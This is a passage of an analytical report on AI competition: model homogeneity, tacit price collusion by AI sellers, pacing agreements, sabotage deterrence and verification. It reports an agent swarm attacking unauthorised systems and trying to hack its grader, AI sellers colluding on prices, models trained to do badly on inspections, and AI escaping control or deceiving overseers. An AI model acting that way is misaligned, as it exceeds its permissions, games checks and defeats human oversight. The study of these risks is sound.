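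A changing environment can preserve variety in behaviour without always preserving a variety of competitors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study a setting in which one of two behaviours succeeds in each generation and agents that choose the other leave no copies. Suppose the first behaviour succeeds in seven generations out of ten and each successful agent leaves two copies. After ten generations, a lineage in which 70 per cent of members choose the first behaviour has grown to 2.3 times its starting size. A lineage in which 90 per cent choose it has shrunk by half, and one in which every member chooses it dies out in the first generation when that behaviour fails. The best lineage therefore contains both behaviours, but it can still drive out every other lineage.

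Competitors are more likely to survive change if they can stay dormant until conditions improve, as seeds do in soil. Storing an AI model costs very little, so a developer can keep its weights on a disk for years and run it again when customers want it, if the developer survives that long.

Some buyers want more than one model. A hospital might pay for a second opinion from a different model, even a slightly worse one, because it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. This helps smaller competitors only if their models do make different mistakes.

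### How alike the underlying models are

A bank, a hospital and a ministry could buy agents from three companies that all use the same model. Counting products would then exaggerate the variety. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral markets, several founders still had descendants after 25 rounds, but every agent ran on Claude.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition for accuracy could therefore make models more alike without any of them driving out the rest.

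*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally accurate, unbiased forecasts whose errors correlate this strongly reduces the expected squared error by only about 15 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people according to the paper, the reduction would be 53 per cent. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore add much less than it appears to. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from other research and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

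The evidence on writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. They chose pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs still passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and people may also favour that metaphor.

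Models seem to be converging in some ways but not others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight models from five families, with one release per family from each year between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures that included meaning, vocabulary and layout. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly, although their overall meaning moved closer together. Most of the models were small, so the largest ones may differ. If the pattern holds for them, the number of agents sharing a model matters more than the number of companies making models.

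Models also differ greatly in how they treat others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. They were similarly good at coordinating, but in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. The two did not face all the same opponents, but this can't explain most of the gap, because after an opponent had cooperated, Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent.

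Cooperation also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. If a developer's next model may behave quite differently from its last, a cooperative model's success in the market may not lead to a cooperative successor.

### Whether copies act as one competitor

If one model came to run most agents, the agents might still compete with one another. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines a model that starts seventeen copies of itself to do a job, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. The answer depends on whether one counts models, running copies or sets of shared goals.

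Pricing experiments can test whether four sellers are really one competitor, because if they were, they would all charge the monopoly price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets in which four sellers each used a cheap AI model to set prices. Each model was told to maximise its own firm's profit and had no way to communicate with the others. A seller that lowered its price from about 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and cut each rival's to 0.08.

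Four copies of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over ordinary competitors, compared with 72 per cent for four copies of Gemini and 24 per cent for four of DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive on average than single-model markets, although those with one copy of each model were. Sharing a model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sellers to act together.

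How far AI sellers raise prices also depends on their instructions and how many of them there are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two sellers running on the same model, both told to pursue long-term profit, set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about its rival's past prices. With three sellers pursuing long-term profit it was 36 per cent, but with five it was only 3 per cent. Thousands of copies working for different owners would probably find it even harder to keep prices high without communicating.

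Similar models seem to work together more easily. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open-weight models in every combination, including with themselves, and measured how similarly each pair represented the same texts internally. In a game where one model gave a hint and the other guessed a secret word, the most similar pairs were predicted to make about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in a game where each model asked for a share of a dollar and both got nothing if the requests totalled more than a dollar. Making the same choice was not enough to earn money in this game, since two copies that both asked for 60 cents would get nothing.

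Copies of a model would come closer to being one competitor if they could communicate, shared a memory and pursued the same goal whichever firm each one served. The owner of a closed model can also connect the copies it hosts, because it can change them all with one update, even if they work for rival customers. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

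Selection could also favour different behaviour if an AI's copies all act alike. In the earlier example from Lo and Zhao's model, where people restore helpful AIs after a shared fault, a lineage does best when a fifth of its copies help. Lo and Zhao show that if all the copies must do the same thing in each generation, mixing the two behaviours is no longer an advantage, and selection favours either always helping or never helping.

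With the numbers in that example, a lineage that always helps stays the same size over ten generations. A lineage that never helps doubles nine times, which multiplies its size by 512, but the fault reduces it to the fraction of copies that recover. It does better than the helping lineage if more than one copy in 512 recovers, whereas the threshold with independent copies was about 18 per cent. If copies acted together, the helping lineage would therefore do better only if people made almost no mistakes about which AIs to restore.

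## Whether rivals can slow down together or hold a leader back

A slower race would give people more time to correct harmful AI agents before they spread, and give governments more time to respond if one developer pulled ahead. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Competitors could try to solve this by agreeing to slow down together, or by threatening anyone who refuses.

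### The campaign to pace the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. By September it had 1,386 signers. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

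Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers couldn't learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

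Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
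3. Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. None of them named a speed, which limited their commitment. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed to slow the race.

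Limits on AI development could protect the leader or hold it back, depending on their design. A cap on capability hurts the leader most, because followers can keep improving until they reach the cap. A limit on how fast each company may improve keeps the companies in the same order. Compulsory tests are hardest on small companies. A test that costs $50 million takes 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the income of one that earns $100 million.

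In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still rejected a complete stop, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about three to eight months, depending on the measurement. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on, a lead of that size would disappear in 6 to 16 months. By then, the slowdown would have delayed the frontier by three to eight months, less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

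American companies have unreleased models, so their lead may be longer than public tests suggest. Followers also learn from the leader's models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leader did. Even so, the plan seems to depend heavily on its third step.

China may have little reason to agree to a joint slowdown. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping export controls on chips, and Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, but an agreement that locked in their effects would be bad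 for China, so American negotiators might have to offer to relax them.

### When companies would slow down out of self-interest

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the companies can change speed at any time in response to each other.

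A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability is above the threshold. Once either company's capability passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain above the threshold until it rises to meet them.

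A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose that at full speed α is 20 per cent a year and β is 10 per cent, and that the risk of disaster, λ, is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. Two companies start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by 20 − 10 = 10 per cent a year. If both pace, which here means moving at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), their profits grow by 5 per cent a year and they face no risk. Both companies therefore do better by pacing if λ is above 5 per cent a year. In general, the condition is λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

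A risk above 5 per cent makes pacing possible, but does not guarantee it. A company may have a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold's speed, the leader can keep everyone safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up half of its 20 per cent growth, or 10 percentage points a year. It would get 5 of those points back if the rival slowed down too, but this rival won't. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above 10 per cent, or (1 − *g*)α. A company without a lead can't reduce the risk at all, because its rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

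The table shows what each outcome is worth to a company, in multiples of its current yearly profit, if it discounts future profits at 15 per cent a year. The fourth column covers the case where each company can see the other's progress immediately.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 11.1 | Only racing | None |
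| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing | 8.2 years |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing | No limit |

In the two middle rows, both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. They can sustain pacing if each promises to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other breaks the agreement.

The first row is the most worrying because the companies race even though a risk of 4 per cent a year adds up to a 33 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. They do so because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies took account of the harm to society. Faster safety research would also help. If *g* rose to 0.8, pacing would become possible at a risk of 2 per cent, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at risks above 4 per cent.

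When the companies start also matters, because if the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to pause, which stops their growth while the danger continues. With a risk of 8 per cent, they would rather race than pause for more than about 2.3 years.

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader who slows down lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together. This would prevent a runaway lead as well as a disaster. But a leader may refuse if safety is far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting. Amodei instead proposes that China slow down while the United States stays ahead.

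### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that breaks the agreement can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. With *g* at 0.5 and a delay of two years, it gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress, which it keeps if both then race. The last column of the table gives the delay beyond which a company benefits from breaking the agreement. Hidden progress also means that both companies might race at any level of risk, even 12 per cent.

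AI companies can grow much faster than the ones in this example. If growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as high, the delay limit in the second row would fall from 2.1 years to about 11 weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators like METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's internal progress. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan, but only if the evaluators can tell rivals how far the company has got. In Amodei's plan, evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment suggest that companies would resist sharing more.

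In the model, a leader earns more but can never shut its rival out, which is the outcome that most worries people who fear a runaway lead. A company that expected to gain a decisive advantage would have little to fear from a rival's threat to race forever. The companies in the model also agree on where the threshold is and how great the risk is. Real companies may disagree, and one that wrongly believes the risk is 3 per cent will race even if its rival correctly believes it is 12 per cent.

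### Threatening to sabotage a leader

Rivals can't punish a leader by racing if none of them can catch it, but they might be able to punish it through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable any AI project that came close to achieving it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, as outlines of how the threat of destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

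Such a threat works only if states can tell who is cheating. Suppose a government values dominance at 10, the present balance at 5 and suffering sabotage at 2. If rivals detect and stop 70 per cent of attempts at dominance, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so the government holds back. If they stop only half, an attempt is worth 6, so the government makes one. False alarms also weaken the threat. If rivals mistakenly attack one in five governments that hold back, restraint is worth only 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, the same as an attempt when rivals stop 70 per cent of them.

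Rendall and colleagues point out that governments may disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, don't show what software it is running.

Timing is also harder than in nuclear deterrence, because a saboteur has to succeed before the leader's AI is good enough to stop the attack, while a nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked. Governments might have only months during an intelligence explosion to notice the danger and agree on a response. In RAND's simulations, even strong measures against an intelligence explosion usually failed, and they did best when they began early. But an early attack would hit data centres that might look much like any others, and copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

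Sabotage could start a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks might leave a state unaware that its defences no longer worked, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

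Deterrence by sabotage is most plausible against a slow project in a few large, visible data centres. It would probably be weakest against a fast, secret project, the kind most likely to produce a runaway lead.

### What governments and companies have agreed

Neither of the two main agreements reached in September 2026 limits how fast anyone may develop AI. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It asks for four levels of checks on companies, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to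 make AI more capable and independent.

The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

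The White House showed little interest in limiting the pace of AI development. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, though Basu notes that the document refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". But Berkowitz reports that in September some members of Congress were pleading with House Speaker Mike Johnson not to send them home before they had acted on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

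### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can measure. Computing power is the obvious choice, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But software keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, the same number of chips can do eight times as much after three years, so capability would still grow under a fixed limit on chips. These gains also make cheating easier. After four doublings, a country that had hidden one-sixteenth of its chips could do as much with them as it once did with all of them.

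Inspectors could instead test what both released and unreleased models can do. They would need access to training as well as finished models, since a developer could show them a weaker version or train a model to do badly on the tests. Companies in the same country might accept a neutral evaluator, but rival governments would worry that inspectors were spies, and the leader would have the most to lose if its methods leaked. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor agreements. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a rival's systems and report only whether they complied with the agreement, but both governments would have to trust the inspector.

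Verification only has to catch serious violations before the cheater's lead becomes too large for anyone to reverse. The time available depends on how fast AI can improve itself, so inspections that are fast enough today might be too slow in a few years.

### Whether to build one project together

Rivals that do not trust one another's projects could build the most advanced AI together and forbid anyone else to compete. They would no longer need to race one another and could spend as long as they liked on safety tests. But a project able to stop every challenger could itself become a singleton.

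Much would depend on who controlled the project. If a majority of members could decide, the rest would fear being outvoted, which was part of why Stalin rejected Baruch's plan for atomic energy. If every member had a veto, no majority could use the project against the others, but the project might often be stuck. If ten members each independently rejected 5 per cent of proposals, only about 60 per cent would pass. A member could also leave and take trained staff with it. The race would then resume with the competitors closer together than before, which makes them more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

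Shared ownership offers less protection against the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might place itself above all other states, but that a superintelligence beyond human control might take that position instead. A joint project could prevent any one state from dominating the others and still produce an AI that dominates them all. If all its members relied on the same design, its flaws would affect them all, and there might be no comparably capable system to help contain the AI.

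Rivals could keep separate projects instead of forming a joint one, but agree on common limits and share test results and warnings. This avoids giving one organisation control of everything, but depends on inspections that work. If inspections can't work, the case for a joint project is stronger. Its members could develop at least two systems independently, and spread the hardware across several countries so that no government could run either system alone. That would make it much harder for one member to seize control, but would not stop a system that could deceive all the members.
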